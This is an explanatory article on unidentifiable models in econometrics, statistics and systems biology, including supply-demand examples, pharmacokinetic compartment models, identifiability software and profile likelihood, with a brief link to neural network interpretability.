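# How statistics, econometrics and systems biology handle unidentifiable models, and what neural network interpretation can borrow

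## What it means for a model to be unidentifiable

In statistics, a model is unidentifiable when two or more different settings of its parameters predict exactly the same observable data. No amount of this data can show which setting is the true one. Economists face this problem when they estimate how buyers respond to prices, and biologists face it when they infer reaction rates inside a cell from the few substances they can measure. Recently, it has also become a problem for researchers who study the insides of trained neural networks, because several different explanations of one network can pass the same tests.

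### Supply and demand

The standard example is a competitive market for a single good. A demand curve gives the quantity that buyers want at each price, and a supply curve gives the quantity that sellers offer. An economist observes only one price and one quantity for each period, which mark the point where that period's two curves cross. Both curves shift between periods for unrecorded reasons, so the data form a cloud of crossing points. The economist wants to recover the slopes of both curves from this cloud.

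Suppose the true curves are these, with q for quantity, p for price, and u and v for unrecorded shifts that average zero:

- demand: q = 10 − p + u
- supply: q = 2 + p + v

Suppose demand is q = 10 − p + u and supply is q = 2 + p + v, where the shifts u and v average zero. Without shifts, the two curves cross at a price of 4 and a quantity of 6. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, imagined a prankster who knows the true equations and mixes them. Two thirds of the demand equation plus one third of the supply equation gives q = 22/3 − p/3 + u′, which slopes downward like a demand curve. Two fifths of demand plus three fifths of supply gives q = 26/5 + p/5 + v′, which slopes upward like a supply curve. (The weights are Koopmans's; the slopes and intercepts are made up for illustration.) Every price and quantity that satisfies the true pair also satisfies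 the false pair, because the false equations are weighted averages of the true ones. The new shifts u′ and v′ also average zero. If the economist has assumed nothing more about the shifts, no number of observations can distinguish the true pair from the false one.

Although both pairs of curves match everything the economist has observed, they imply different results when somebody intervenes. If the government taxes sellers 2 per unit, the quantity traded falls from 6 to 5 under the true curves but only to 5.75 under the false ones. To tell the pairs apart, the economist needs a different kind of information, for instance a record of something, such as rainfall, that shifts supply but not demand.

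Economists needed several decades to state the problem clearly. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, credits Philip Wright with recognising it in 1915, when he pointed out that an apparently upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, traced out by shifting demand. Working (1927), in *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?*, explained more generally that whether a fitted curve resembles demand or supply depends on which of the two varies more. In 1934, Ragnar Frisch approached the problem through measurement error. If both variables in a regression contain errors, the data may only confine the slope to a range. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, counts Frisch's work among the earliest examples of such bounds.

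Koopmans and Reiersol formulated the identification problem in general terms in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (1950), and saw the same problem in psychology, biometrics and the design of experiments. *On Structural Identifiability* (1970) brought a version of it to mathematical biology, where the question was how much measurements of a system's inputs and outputs can reveal about its internal structure.

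### The definitions

Let θ stand for the parameters, whether one number or a long list. A model is then a map that assigns to each θ a probability distribution P(θ) over the data an analyst could observe.

- Two parameter values are **observationally equivalent** if they predict exactly the same observable data, that is, if P(θ) = P(θ′).
- A quantity is **identifiable** if it takes the same value in every model consistent with unlimited data and the stated assumptions.
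- The **identified set** of a quantity contains all the values consistent with the distribution of the data and the stated assumptions. For an identifiable quantity it holds a single value.
- The model as a whole is identifiable if no two different parameter values are observationally equivalent, which makes the map one-to-one.

Dufour and Hsiao (2007) give a simple example in *Identification*. Suppose a measurement follows a normal distribution with mean μ₁ − μ₂. The pairs (3, 1) and (10, 8) both give a mean of 2, so they are observationally equivalent. The difference μ₁ − μ₂ is identifiable, but neither parameter is identifiable by itself, and the identified set for μ₁ is the entire number line. Assumptions can shrink this set. If the difference is 2 and the analyst knows that both parameters lie between 0 and 5, then μ₁ must lie between 2 and 5. Because the identified set depends on the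 assumptions as much as on the data, it makes little sense to ask whether a quantity is identifiable without specifying the model.

"Unlimited data" is an idealisation. Koopmans and Reiersol treat exact knowledge of the data's distribution as a limit that statistical inference approaches as samples grow but never reaches. Assuming we have that knowledge lets us separate what we could learn from unlimited data from what we can learn from a particular sample.

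The same definitions apply to rival mechanisms. *Statistical Identifiability*, an encyclopedia article, treats the parameter problem as part of a broader one: infinitely many models can explain any given set of observations. Accident records are a classic example. Suppose each worker in a factory has a fixed accident rate, and these rates follow a gamma distribution across workers. The number of accidents per worker in a year then follows a negative binomial distribution. The yearly counts also follow a negative binomial distribution if all workers start out alike and each accident raises a worker's risk of another by a constant amount. Yearly counts therefore can't distinguish the two mechanisms, even with data on a million workers. Here too, a different kind of observation could help. The factory's overall accident rate stays level during the year under the first mechanism but climbs under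 the second, so the dates of the accidents could distinguish them.

Failures of uniqueness also differ in severity. Suppose a measurement follows a normal distribution with mean θ² and variance 1. The data determine θ² but not the sign of θ. Unless θ is zero, it is not **globally identifiable**, because the parameter space contains an equivalent value, −θ. It is still **locally identifiable**, meaning that some small neighbourhood around it contains no other equivalent value. Lewbel notes that local identification may be enough in practice if theory supplies the missing information, such as the sign of an effect. The supply-and-demand model is not even locally identifiable. Mixing 99.9% of the demand equation with 0.1% of the supply equation gives a false demand curve very close to the true one, and smaller shares of the supply equation bring it arbitrarily close.

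### Three troubles with similar symptoms

An analyst fitting an unidentifiable model may at first notice only that the fitting program returns different answers from different starting points, that the error ranges are enormous, or that the estimates make no sense. Too little data can cause all of these problems in an identifiable model, and a wrong model can cause some of them.

Dufour and Hsiao's example is simple enough to show all three problems. If the variance is 1, the estimate of μ₁ − μ₂ has a standard error of 0.1 with 100 independent measurements and 0.01 with 10,000. This error comes from having too little data, so collecting more reduces it. But μ₁ itself is as undetermined after 10,000 measurements as it was before the first.

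Suppose the analyst assumes that μ₂ = 3μ₁ to get a single answer. Then μ₁ must equal minus one half of the difference, and the estimate converges as the sample grows. If the assumption is false, the estimate converges on a wrong value, and the error range keeps shrinking around it. The data cannot show that the assumption is false, because the restricted model can still produce every possible mean. Koopmans and Reiersol call an assumption "observationally restrictive" if it rules out some distributions the model would otherwise allow, and only such assumptions can be tested. If the analyst had wrongly assumed a normal distribution for data with a long tail, a large sample would have revealed the mismatch, though it would not have corrected the model.

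Koopmans and Reiersol warned against adding an assumption to an unidentifiable model just because the researcher wants a unique answer. In their view, a model should rest on prior knowledge of the subject and perhaps on simplicity.

It can be hard to tell from one dataset whether a model has no unique answer or there is too little data to find it. Lewbel quotes a conjecture by the econometrician Denis Sargan that, in finite samples, an almost unidentifiable model will behave much like an exactly unidentifiable one. This is a good reason to examine the model's equations before concluding that the sample is too small.

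### The Fisher information matrix

One general way to examine them starts from the **likelihood**, which is the probability, or probability density, that the model assigns to the observed data Y at a given θ. It is written f(Y; θ) and treated as a function of θ, with the data held fixed. Observationally equivalent parameter values have the same likelihood on every dataset, so if they form a continuous line, the likelihood is flat along it.

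The **Fisher information matrix** detects flatness of this kind. It measures how sharply the predicted data change as each parameter, or pair of parameters, changes. Its entry for parameters i and j is

I(θ)ᵢⱼ = E[ (∂ log f(Y; θ) / ∂θᵢ) × (∂ log f(Y; θ) / ∂θⱼ) ]

where E stands for the average over data generated at θ. In the example with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance 1, a single measurement gives a matrix whose first row is (1, −1) and whose second row is (−1, 1). The ones on the diagonal mean that moving either parameter alone changes the predictions. Each row sums to zero, which means that raising both parameters by the same amount changes nothing. A matrix with such a direction is singular: it has no inverse.

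Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, proved that a parameter vector is locally identifiable at a regular point exactly when the information matrix is invertible. A point is regular if the rank of the matrix stays constant in a neighbourhood around it. The rank is the number of independent parameter directions in which the predictions respond. The theorem also requires that the model be reasonably smooth and that the range of possible data not depend on the parameters.

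We can apply it to supply and demand by counting parameters. Suppose the shifts u and v are jointly normal and may be correlated. The model then has seven parameters: two slopes, two intercepts, two variances and a covariance. Prices and quantities are also jointly normal, so five numbers (two means, two variances and a covariance) describe their distribution completely. The seven-by-seven information matrix therefore has rank at most five and is singular everywhere. The two missing dimensions match the prankster's freedom to choose both slopes. A later note with the same title as Rothenberg's article, *Identification in Parametric Models* (2022), treats the case of independent shifts. Independence removes the covariance from the parameters, leaving six, which is still one more than five numbers can determine.

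The example with mean θ² shows two limits of the theorem. Its information matrix is the single number 4θ². At θ = 1 this equals 4, so θ is locally identifiable there, but θ = −1 fits equally well, so an invertible matrix does not guarantee global identifiability. At θ = 0 the information is zero, yet θ is globally identifiable there because no other value gives a mean of zero. The theorem does not apply at that point because the matrix has rank 0 there and rank 1 on either side. A singular matrix is therefore strong reason to suspect that a parameter is not locally identifiable, but it proves this only if the point is regular.

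### The vocabulary of network interpretation

Researchers who interpret neural networks are in the unusual position of already knowing every parameter. A trained network's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the network on any input. The researchers still need to explain how the network works, which is the goal of mechanistic interpretability. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the field's aim as showing how a network transforms and combines information across its layers to produce behaviour.

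For a given input, each neuron in the network computes a number, its **activation**. A **circuit** is a subgraph of the network's components and connections that researchers propose as the cause of a given behaviour. They test such proposals by overwriting activations while the network runs. **Ablation** replaces an activation with zero or an average, and **patching** replaces it with its value on another input. For example, in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model a question about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. When Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 neurons from a question whose answer is Simba, the model answered Simba.

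The result can depend on the choice of intervention. In another of Yavuz's experiments, on questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one by 27%. Replacing the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect, because those activations hardly vary from question to question. So a claim that some neurons matter for a behaviour is incomplete without the intervention used to test it.

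**Faithfulness** is how closely a circuit, run with the rest of the network ablated or patched, reproduces the full network's behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measure the shortfall as the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the network's. Borrowing the term from statistics, they call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria. More than one circuit can score perfectly on faithfulness, and in networks small enough to search exhaustively, they found many perfect circuits for the same behaviour.

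## Checking whether perfect data would give a unique answer

Before collecting any data, an analyst can check whether perfect data would give a unique answer, because the check needs only the model's equations and a list of the planned measurements. *Show me some ID*, an article on identification software for the social sciences, recommends doing this while planning a study, since gathering data for an unidentifiable model can waste a lot of money and effort.

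Economists developed a version of this check for equations that hold at the same time, such as supply and demand, while biologists developed one for systems that change over time. Biologists use the term **structural identifiability** for whether an analyst could recover a model's parameters from perfect, noise-free data, given the model's form and the quantities measured.

### An instrument for the demand curve

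Suppose a market has demand q = 10 − p and supply q = 2 + p − w, where w is a recorded cost, such as the price of sellers' fuel. We leave out the random shifts for now. When w is 0, the curves cross at a price of 4 and a quantity of 6. When w rises to 2, supply becomes q = p, and the curves cross at a price of 5 and a quantity of 5. Buyers do not respond to w, so the demand curve does not move and both points lie on it. Its slope is therefore (5 − 6)/(5 − 4) = −1.

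The same two points do not determine the supply slope, because each lies on a different supply curve. Koopmans's prankster can still forge the supply equation by adding 3/2 of it to −1/2 of the demand equation, which gives q = −2 + 2p − 1.5w. The forged equation has a slope of 2 instead of 1, yet it fits both points. The prankster cannot forge the demand equation this way, because mixing in any of the supply equation would bring in w, which the model does not allow in demand.

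Economists call the assumption that w is absent from the demand equation an **exclusion restriction**, and they call w an **instrument** for the demand slope. If we put the random shifts u and v back into demand and supply and solve for price and quantity, we get the "reduced form":

- p = 4 + w/2 + (u − v)/2
- q = 6 − w/2 + (u + v)/2

If w is independent of u and v, the shifts average out over many periods. Each extra unit of w then raises the average price by a half and lowers the average quantity by a half, so the ratio is again −1.

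This result depends on the exclusion restriction being true. Suppose more expensive fuel also leaves buyers with less to spend, so that demand is q = 10 − p − w/2. Raising w from 0 to 2 then raises the price from 4 to 4.5 and lowers the quantity from 6 to 4.5. An analyst who still assumes that w doesn't affect buyers will calculate a demand slope of −3 instead of the true −1, and won't be able to detect the mistake by collecting more data of the same kind.

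Identifying the supply slope requires another assumption or another variable. If buyers' income shifts demand but not supply, it serves as an instrument for that slope. Koopmans shows that assuming u and v are independent would also identify the slope here. A forged supply equation contains some of the demand shift u, so its own shift would be correlated with u, violating the assumption.

### The order and rank conditions

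Larger systems need a more systematic check. Koopmans gives two conditions for a linear system of G equations in which the analyst's only restrictions are to exclude variables from particular equations. The first, the **order condition**, is that an equation must exclude at least G − 1 of the system's variables. This is necessary but not sufficient for identifying the equation.

The **rank condition** is both necessary and sufficient for an equation to be identifiable. It uses a matrix of the coefficients that the equation's excluded variables have in the other G − 1 equations, with one row for each of those equations. The condition holds if the rows are linearly independent. Adding any mixture of the other equations would then introduce at least one excluded variable, so the result could not be mistaken for the original equation.

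With two equations, each must exclude at least one variable to pass the count. The demand equation excludes w, which has a coefficient of −1 in supply, so it meets both conditions. The supply equation excludes nothing, so it fails the count. If w had no effect on supply, the demand equation would still pass the count but fail the rank condition, because changes in w would not affect price or quantity.

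In a system of three equations, an equation can exclude enough variables to pass the count and still not be identifiable. Suppose we add an equation for the price of a rival good, so that demand must now exclude two variables. Suppose also that it excludes fuel cost and rainfall, which both appear in the supply equation but not in the rival-good equation. Demand passes the count, but we can mix it with the rival-good equation without bringing in fuel cost or rainfall. Even with perfect data, we couldn't tell this mixture from the true demand equation, so demand is still not identifiable.

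Both conditions assume that the analyst has fixed the scale of each equation. The equations q = 10 − p and 2q = 20 − 2p describe the same line, so economists usually set one coefficient to 1. This choice, called a **normalisation**, picks one way of writing the equation without ruling out any market behaviour.

Koopmans used the conditions to settle a dispute about investment. In a simple Keynesian model, savings and investment are equal, and both depend on this year's and last year's income. The two equations therefore contain the same variables, so no data can separate them. The economist Ezekiel had tried to solve this by splitting investment into four types, such as housing and business equipment. Koopmans points out that the larger model meets the rank condition because Ezekiel also added variables that affect only some types of investment, such as a building cycle specific to housing.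 Splitting investment was not enough on its own.

Since the rank condition depends on unknown coefficients, the equations alone may not settle whether it holds. The data can help, for instance by showing whether fuel cost moves the price at all. A very small effect causes the separate problem of weak instruments. Testing the exclusion restriction is harder. Koopmans and Reiersol note that when an equation has just enough restrictions to be identifiable, none of them can be tested. Extra restrictions allow a test. If fuel cost and rainfall are both valid instruments, they must give the same demand slope. If one gives −1 and the other −3, something in the model is wrong. Agreement would not prove both instruments valid, because both could give the same wrong slope.

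Even when an equation is not identifiable, the data may determine part of it. In another of Koopmans's examples, demand depends on price and on this year's and last year's income, while supply depends on price alone. Mixing the two equations multiplies both income coefficients by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. The data determine how much past income matters relative to present income, but not how demand responds to price. The ratio is an **identifiable combination**, a function of the parameters whose value the data determine without determining each parameter separately.

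### Eliminating the unmeasured variables

Biologists often face the same problem with a drug that moves between blood and tissue. They model the body as two compartments, inject the drug into the blood and measure it only there. *On Structural Identifiability* deals particularly with such models.

Let x₁ be the amount in the blood, x₂ the amount in the tissue and r the known rate of injection. The drug passes from blood to tissue at rate k₂₁ and back at rate k₁₂. It leaves the body from the blood at rate k₀₁ and from the tissue at rate k₀₂. A prime marks a rate of change over time:

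- x₁′ = r + k₁₂x₂ − (k₀₁ + k₂₁)x₁
- x₂′ = k₂₁x₁ − (k₀₂ + k₁₂)x₂

We measure only y = x₁, so we eliminate x₂ to find out what we can learn from y. We define A = k₀₁ + k₂₁, B = k₀₂ + k₁₂ and C = k₁₂k₂₁.

1. Rearranging the blood equation gives k₁₂x₂ = y′ + Ay − r.
2. Differentiating this gives k₁₂x₂′ = y″ + Ay′ − r′.
3. Multiplying the tissue equation by k₁₂ gives k₁₂x₂′ = Cy − B(k₁₂x₂).
4. Substituting the first two results into the third and collecting terms gives y″ + (A + B)y′ + (AB − C)y = r′ + Br.

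The last line is an **input-output equation**, which contains only the injection, the measurement and the parameters. If the body contains no drug at the start, two sets of rates that give the same coefficients predict the same measurements for every injection schedule. The coefficients A + B, AB − C and B determine only A, B and C, and these three numbers are not enough to determine the four unknown rates. Eisenberg (2013), in *Generalizing the differential algebra approach to input-output equations in structural identifiability*, works through a version in which the blood volume is also unknown. The volume is identifiable, but the data again determine only the combinations A, B and C of the rates.

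Suppose the data give A = 3, B = 2 and C = 2. Without further restrictions, k₂₁ could be any number except zero, but rates cannot be negative, which narrows the range. Since k₀₁ + k₂₁ = 3, k₂₁ is at most 3, and since k₁₂k₂₁ = 2, k₁₂ must be at least 2/3. Similarly, since k₀₂ + k₁₂ = 2, k₁₂ is at most 2, so k₂₁ must be at least 1. The identified set is therefore the interval from 2/3 to 2 for k₁₂ and from 1 to 3 for k₂₁.

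The table shows three sets of rates that fit the blood data equally well. The last column gives the share of a dose that eventually leaves the body from the tissue, which equals k₀₂k₂₁/(AB − C).

| k₂₁ | k₁₂ | k₀₁ | k₀₂ | Share leaving from the tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/3 | 100% |

If the analyst assumes that no drug leaves the body from the tissue (k₀₂ = 0), only the first row remains and each rate has a unique value. Without that assumption, perfect blood data are compatible with any share of the drug leaving from the tissue, from none to all.

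Bounding the parameters of unidentifiable models goes back to *Complete parameter bounds and quasiidentifiability conditions* (DiStefano, 1983), which dealt with a class of linear systems. *Identifiability of load models*, an engineering paper, calls a parameter "interval identifiable" if infinitely many values fit but the model's constraints give it finite upper and lower bounds.

Cobelli and Toffolo (1984), in *Identifiability from parameter bounds. Structural and numerical aspects*, thought such bounds revealed little about a model's structure, though they might be useful in numerical work. They also warned that picking a single value from an interval adds a hidden constraint to the model. In the example, the midpoints of the two intervals are k₂₁ = 2 and k₁₂ = 4/3. Their product is 8/3 instead of the required 2, so using both midpoints would contradict the data. Choosing k₂₁ = 2 and k₁₂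 = 1 fits the data but amounts to assuming that exactly half the drug leaves from the tissue. Economists have developed more general methods for working with such bounds.

### Series and symmetries

Elimination belongs to a family of methods called differential algebra. A second approach expands the measured curve as a power series. Suppose the patient receives a single dose of 1 at time zero. The blood level starts at 1, and its first three derivatives at that moment are −A, A² + C and −(A³ + 2AC + BC). In the example these equal −3, 11 and −43. The first gives A, then the second gives C and the third gives B. Later derivatives add no information, because the input-output equation already determines them.

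For a more complicated model, it is hard to know how many derivatives to take. If the first ten leave a parameter undetermined, the eleventh might still determine it. Hong, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2018) write in *Global Identifiability of Differential Models* that earlier series methods had reliable stopping rules only in special cases. They proved a general rule and used it in their program, SIAN.

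Another approach is to look for symmetries, which are changes to the parameters and unmeasured variables that leave the measurements unchanged. In the drug model, we can double the amount in the tissue, double k₂₁ and halve k₁₂, then adjust k₀₁ and k₀₂ to keep A and B constant. This takes us from the first row of the table to the second. Finding a symmetry proves that the parameters it changes are not identifiable and shows how they compensate for one another. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the parameters are identifiable, because a search for continuous changes like this one would miss the symmetry in a model where two rates can only swap places.

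### What the programs can do

The algebra soon becomes too long to do by hand, so researchers use software. DAISY finds input-output equations and examines their coefficients. SIAN combines power series with differential algebra and tests the model at randomly chosen values. It labels each parameter as globally identifiable, only locally identifiable, or not identifiable, and the user sets the probability that the labels are correct. In *SIAN*, Hong, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2018) compared the two programs on a computer with 96 processors, with SIAN's probability set at 99%. The table gives their run times in minutes.

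| Model | DAISY | SIAN |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical reaction | over 6,000 | under 1 |
| HIV | over 6,600 | under 1 |
| Seasonal epidemic | over 6,600 | under 1 |
| Cholera | 30 | 3 |
| Protein complex | over 6,600 | 47 |
| Pharmacokinetics | over 7,800 | 962 |

A newer program, StructuralIdentifiability.jl, uses input-output equations again but eliminates the unmeasured variables one at a time, choosing the order as it goes. Dong, Goodbrake and colleagues (2021), in *Differential elimination for dynamical models via projections with applications to structural identifiability*, report that it solved problems no earlier program could. Much of its speed comes from a change of variables that removes unwanted factors early. This cut the time for a pharmacokinetics model from 93 seconds to 18, and for an epidemic model from more than five hours to 29 seconds. These times are not directly comparable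 with those in the table, which come from a different test.

Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, concluded that checking structural identifiability was essentially no longer a bottleneck for models of this type. They cited a procedure that found two groups of unidentifiable parameters in a model with 21 variables and 75 parameters, and rewrote the model within minutes. But they expected difficulty with models with many interlinked unidentifiable parameters, which are common when researchers measure only a few of the variables.

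The programs' labels apply to almost all parameter values, but not necessarily to every one. Suppose a population grows at rate θ from an unknown starting size. The programs will label θ globally identifiable, but if the starting size is zero, the population stays at zero and every value of θ fits the data equally well.

The labels also ignore restrictions such as positive rates. In *Web-based Structural Identifiability Analyzer*, Ilmer, Ovchinnikov and Pogudin (2021) ran their toolbox, which uses SIAN, on the seasonal epidemic model. In about seven seconds it reported two possible values for the frequency of the seasonal cycle. Since a frequency is positive in practice, the parameter is in effect globally identifiable. Because it ignores these restrictions, such a program would also label the four drug rates "not identifiable" without reporting their intervals.

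Programs that rely on the coefficients of input-output equations have a further problem. Eisenberg argued that these coefficients contain complete information about identifiability, however the analyst derives them. Ovchinnikov, Pillay and colleagues (2020) showed in *Computing all identifiable functions of parameters for ODE models* that this is guaranteed only if the analyst can combine several experiments with different inputs and starting conditions. A single experiment may provide less information, so DAISY can miss unidentifiable parameters.

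Their example reduces to a measured quantity y that follows y′ = cy + (ac + b)r, where r is a known input and c is an unknown constant that can differ between experiments. One experiment determines only c and the sum ac + b, although a and b look identifiable because they appear in the coefficients of the input-output equation. If c is 2 and the sum is 7, then a = 3 and b = 1 fit, and so do a = 1 and b = 5. If a second experiment has c = 4 and gives a sum of 13, only a = 3 and b = 1 fit both. Dong and colleagues built a check for this problem into StructuralIdentifiability.jl.

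### Repairing an unidentifiable model

Once the check has found a problem, the analyst can often rewrite the model in terms of identifiable combinations. In the drug model, replace the tissue amount x₂ with z = k₁₂x₂:

- x₁′ = r + z − Ax₁
- z′ = Cx₁ − Bz

The new model has three parameters, all identifiable, and it predicts the same blood levels as the old one. A doctor could use it to predict the effect of a new injection schedule, but not the effect of a second drug that blocked the loss from the tissue, because that effect depends on k₀₂. Koopmans makes the same distinction in economics. Forecasting under unchanged conditions requires only the distribution of the observed variables, while forecasting the effect of a new policy may require the separate parameters.

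Sometimes the identifiable combination is the quantity of interest. Ilmer and colleagues analysed a model of antibodies that bind to a tumour and to normal tissue. The parameters a, b and d are not identifiable, but a + bd is. Here a represents the number of binding sites on normal tissue and bd the number on the tumour, so their sum is the total number of sites. Treating the total as one parameter, and adding together the two variables for bound antibody, removes the problem. A researcher can then estimate the total, but cannot use the simplified model to find how much of the antibody reaches the tumour.

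**Fixing a scale** works when the equivalent models differ only in their units. In a predator-prey model where researchers count only the prey, doubling the number of predators and halving the harm each one does leaves the prey counts unchanged. Ilmer and colleagues remove this ambiguity by measuring predators in units of the harm they do. The model then shows how the predator population rises and falls, but not how many predators there are. Wieland and colleagues note that losing the scale can limit what a model predicts.

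Factor analysis has a similar freedom of **rotation**. Psychologists use the method to explain scores on many tests through a few hidden abilities, or factors. A test's loading on a factor measures how strongly its score depends on that factor. Suppose two tests have loadings of (0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two uncorrelated factors. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees changes the loadings to about (0.57, −0.57) and (0.85, 0). The covariance between the tests is 0.48 either way, so we cannot tell from the scores which pair of factors is correct.

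Koopmans and Reiersol treat the more general case where the factors may be correlated and the equivalent solutions include more than rotations. If there are p factors, the analyst can make the loadings unique by fixing their scale and setting at least p − 1 chosen loadings on each factor to zero, subject to a rank condition. The same conditions apply to supply and demand. The zeros are harmless if the analyst only wants a convenient summary of the scores, but an analyst who interprets the factors as real abilities is also claiming that certain tests do not depend on certain abilities.

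Labels are simpler to deal with. Suppose a population is a mixture of two groups, 30% with an average height of 160 cm and 70% with an average of 175 cm. The data are the same whichever group is called "group 1", so the analyst can always give that label to the shorter one.

The same trick would be a mistake in a chemical reaction where substance X turns into Y at rate k₁ and Y turns into Z at rate k₂. In one experiment that Hong and colleagues analysed, chemists measure the amount of Z and the total light the mixture absorbs, but they do not know how strongly Y absorbs light. The data determine the values of the two rates, but not which value is k₁ and which is k₂. Each rate belongs to a particular step, so declaring k₁ to be the smaller would be a claim about the chemistry.

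**Measuring something more** can show which assignment is correct. The two assignments imply different amounts of Y, so chemists could measure Y directly. Ilmer and colleagues report that a second experiment is also enough, but the software lets the light absorption of X differ between experiments while that of Y stays the same. If X absorbs light equally strongly in both, changing only the starting amounts does not help, because the same swap of rates, with the same adjustment to Y's absorption, fits both experiments.

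One extra measurement can also make the drug model identifiable. The blood data already determine z = k₁₂x₂ at every moment, so a single noise-free measurement of x₂, the amount in the tissue, gives k₁₂. The other three rates then follow from A, B and C.

### Assumptions chosen for convenience

When no further measurement is possible, an analyst can get a unique answer by assuming either that k₀₂ = 0, which means all the drug leaves from the blood, or that k₀₁ = 0, which means it all leaves from the tissue. Both restricted models would fit the data perfectly. Data from a different patient would not show that either assumption was wrong, because each restricted model can produce every combination of A, B and C that the full model can.

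Koopmans and Reiersol warned against this practice as a matter of "scientific honesty". An analyst who knows from other experiments that the tissue cannot break down or excrete the drug has good reason to set k₀₂ to zero. Without such knowledge, the analyst can still report A, B and C, and the intervals for the separate rates.

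## Checking what limited, noisy data can pin down

A model can pass every structural test and still leave its parameters undetermined, because real experiments give a limited number of noisy readings. **Practical identifiability** is whether an analyst can estimate the parameters within finite limits from the data at hand. It depends on the dataset as well as the model, so the analyst checks it after fitting the model to real data, or beforehand with simulated data.

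### An enzyme at low doses

Biochemists describe the speed v of many enzyme reactions with the law

v = Vmax × s / (Km + s)

where s is the dose, meaning the concentration of the substance that the enzyme converts. Vmax is the speed that the reaction approaches at very high doses, and Km is the dose at which it reaches half that speed. The law is structurally identifiable, since two exact readings at different doses determine both parameters.

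Suppose one enzyme has a Vmax of 10 and a Km of 100, and another has a Vmax of 20 and a Km of 200. At a dose of 1, their speeds are 0.0990 and 0.0995. When the dose s is far below Km, the speed is nearly (Vmax/Km) × s, and Vmax/Km is 0.1 for both enzymes. Noisy readings at low doses therefore determine only this ratio. At a dose of 100, the speeds are 5.0 and 6.7, so a single reading there can separate the two enzymes.

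### Tracing a profile

Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2009), in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*, showed how to detect this problem with the **profile likelihood**, which is the best fit obtainable at each fixed value of one parameter when all the others are refitted. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit all the parameters and record the misfit. This is the sum of the squared gaps between readings and predictions, after dividing each gap by its measurement error.
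2. Fix one parameter slightly above its best estimate.
3. Refit all the other parameters and record how far the misfit has risen.
4. Keep moving the fixed value until the rise passes a threshold or the analyst reaches a preset number of steps. Then do the same below the best estimate.

The threshold for 95% confidence is 3.84. If the fixed value is the true one and the errors are normal, the rise in misfit approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. The values with a smaller rise form a 95% confidence interval. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (Liu, Maini and Baker, 2025) uses a threshold of 1.92 because it works with the log-likelihood, which changes by half as much as the misfit.

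The table shows the procedure for the first enzyme, with one reading each at doses 1, 5 and 10 and a measurement error of 0.02. The readings lie exactly on the true curve to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Fixed Km | Refitted Vmax | Rise in misfit | Predicted speed at dose 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.2 |
| 31 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 5.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 93 | 0.9 | 8.4 |
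| 10,000 | 919 | 1.0 | 9.1 |

The data rule out a Km below about 31 but set no upper limit. As Km grows, the best-fitting Vmax grows with it, and the rise in misfit levels off at about 1.1. To see this, the analyst has to refit Vmax at each value of Km. With Vmax held at 10, moving Km from 100 to 110 would raise the misfit by 19, and Km would wrongly look very well determined.

### Reading the curve

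If the profile crosses the threshold on both sides of the best estimate, the data limit the parameter to a finite range. If it has a lowest point but stays below the threshold on at least one side, as with Km, the failure is practical, and more or better data of the same kind will eventually fix it. A completely flat profile indicates a structural failure, and fixing that requires a new kind of measurement or a different model.

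Restrictions on the parameters can hide the flat part of a profile. In the drug model, the profile of k₂₁ would be flat between 1 and 3 and rise outside that range, because values there would require negative rates. An analyst who looked only for two crossings would find them and might miss the structural problem.

Raue and colleagues tested the procedure on a model of a signalling pathway in which a protein called STAT becomes active, forms pairs and enters the cell nucleus. Four of the seven parameters had flat profiles, because the experiment measured STAT only in arbitrary units. The rate of entry into the nucleus had a lower limit of about 0.07 but no upper limit. (These limits are for 68% confidence in all the parameters jointly.)

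The older way to calculate an interval uses only the curvature of the misfit at the best fit, usually through the Fisher information matrix. For the STAT entry rate, this method gave an upper limit of 1.4 where the profile had none. It also fails for the enzyme, where its 95% interval for Km runs from −100 to 300, or from about 14 to 740 if the analyst works with the logarithm of Km. Both intervals have an upper limit, although the data do not impose one. Wieland and colleagues point out that profile intervals do not depend on the choice of scale.

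Profiles still depend on how the analyst treats noise. Wang and Hao (2026), in *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling*, profiled the same STAT pathway and found both an upper and a lower limit for the entry rate. One possible reason is that they weighted all readings equally, whereas Raue and colleagues weighted each one by its measurement error.

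### Weak instruments

Economists have a similar problem when an instrument barely moves the price. In the fuel example, an extra unit of cost changed the average price by 0.5 and the average quantity by −0.5. Suppose fuel is a small part of sellers' costs, so the two effects are only 0.1 and −0.1. Unlimited data would still give a demand slope of −1. But if we estimate each effect from a real sample with a standard error of 0.1, the estimated effect on price could easily be 0.01 or −0.05. Dividing the estimated effect on quantity by such a number can make the slope very large or reverse its sign.

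The usual confidence interval assumes that the estimated slope follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, around the true one. Staiger and Stock (1997), in *Instrumental Variables Regression with Weak Instruments*, showed that this can fail even in very large samples. They studied instruments whose effect shrinks as the sample grows, so that it never stands out from the noise. The distribution of the usual estimate then does not become normal, and the estimate remains biased towards the slope of an ordinary regression of quantity on price, which mixes demand with supply. They suggested worrying about any set of instruments whose F statistic, a measure of how clearly they move the price, is below 10. For a single instrument, this is the square of the estimated effect divided by its standard error. With a standard error of 0.1, it is 25 for an effect of 0.5 and 1 for an effect of 0.1.

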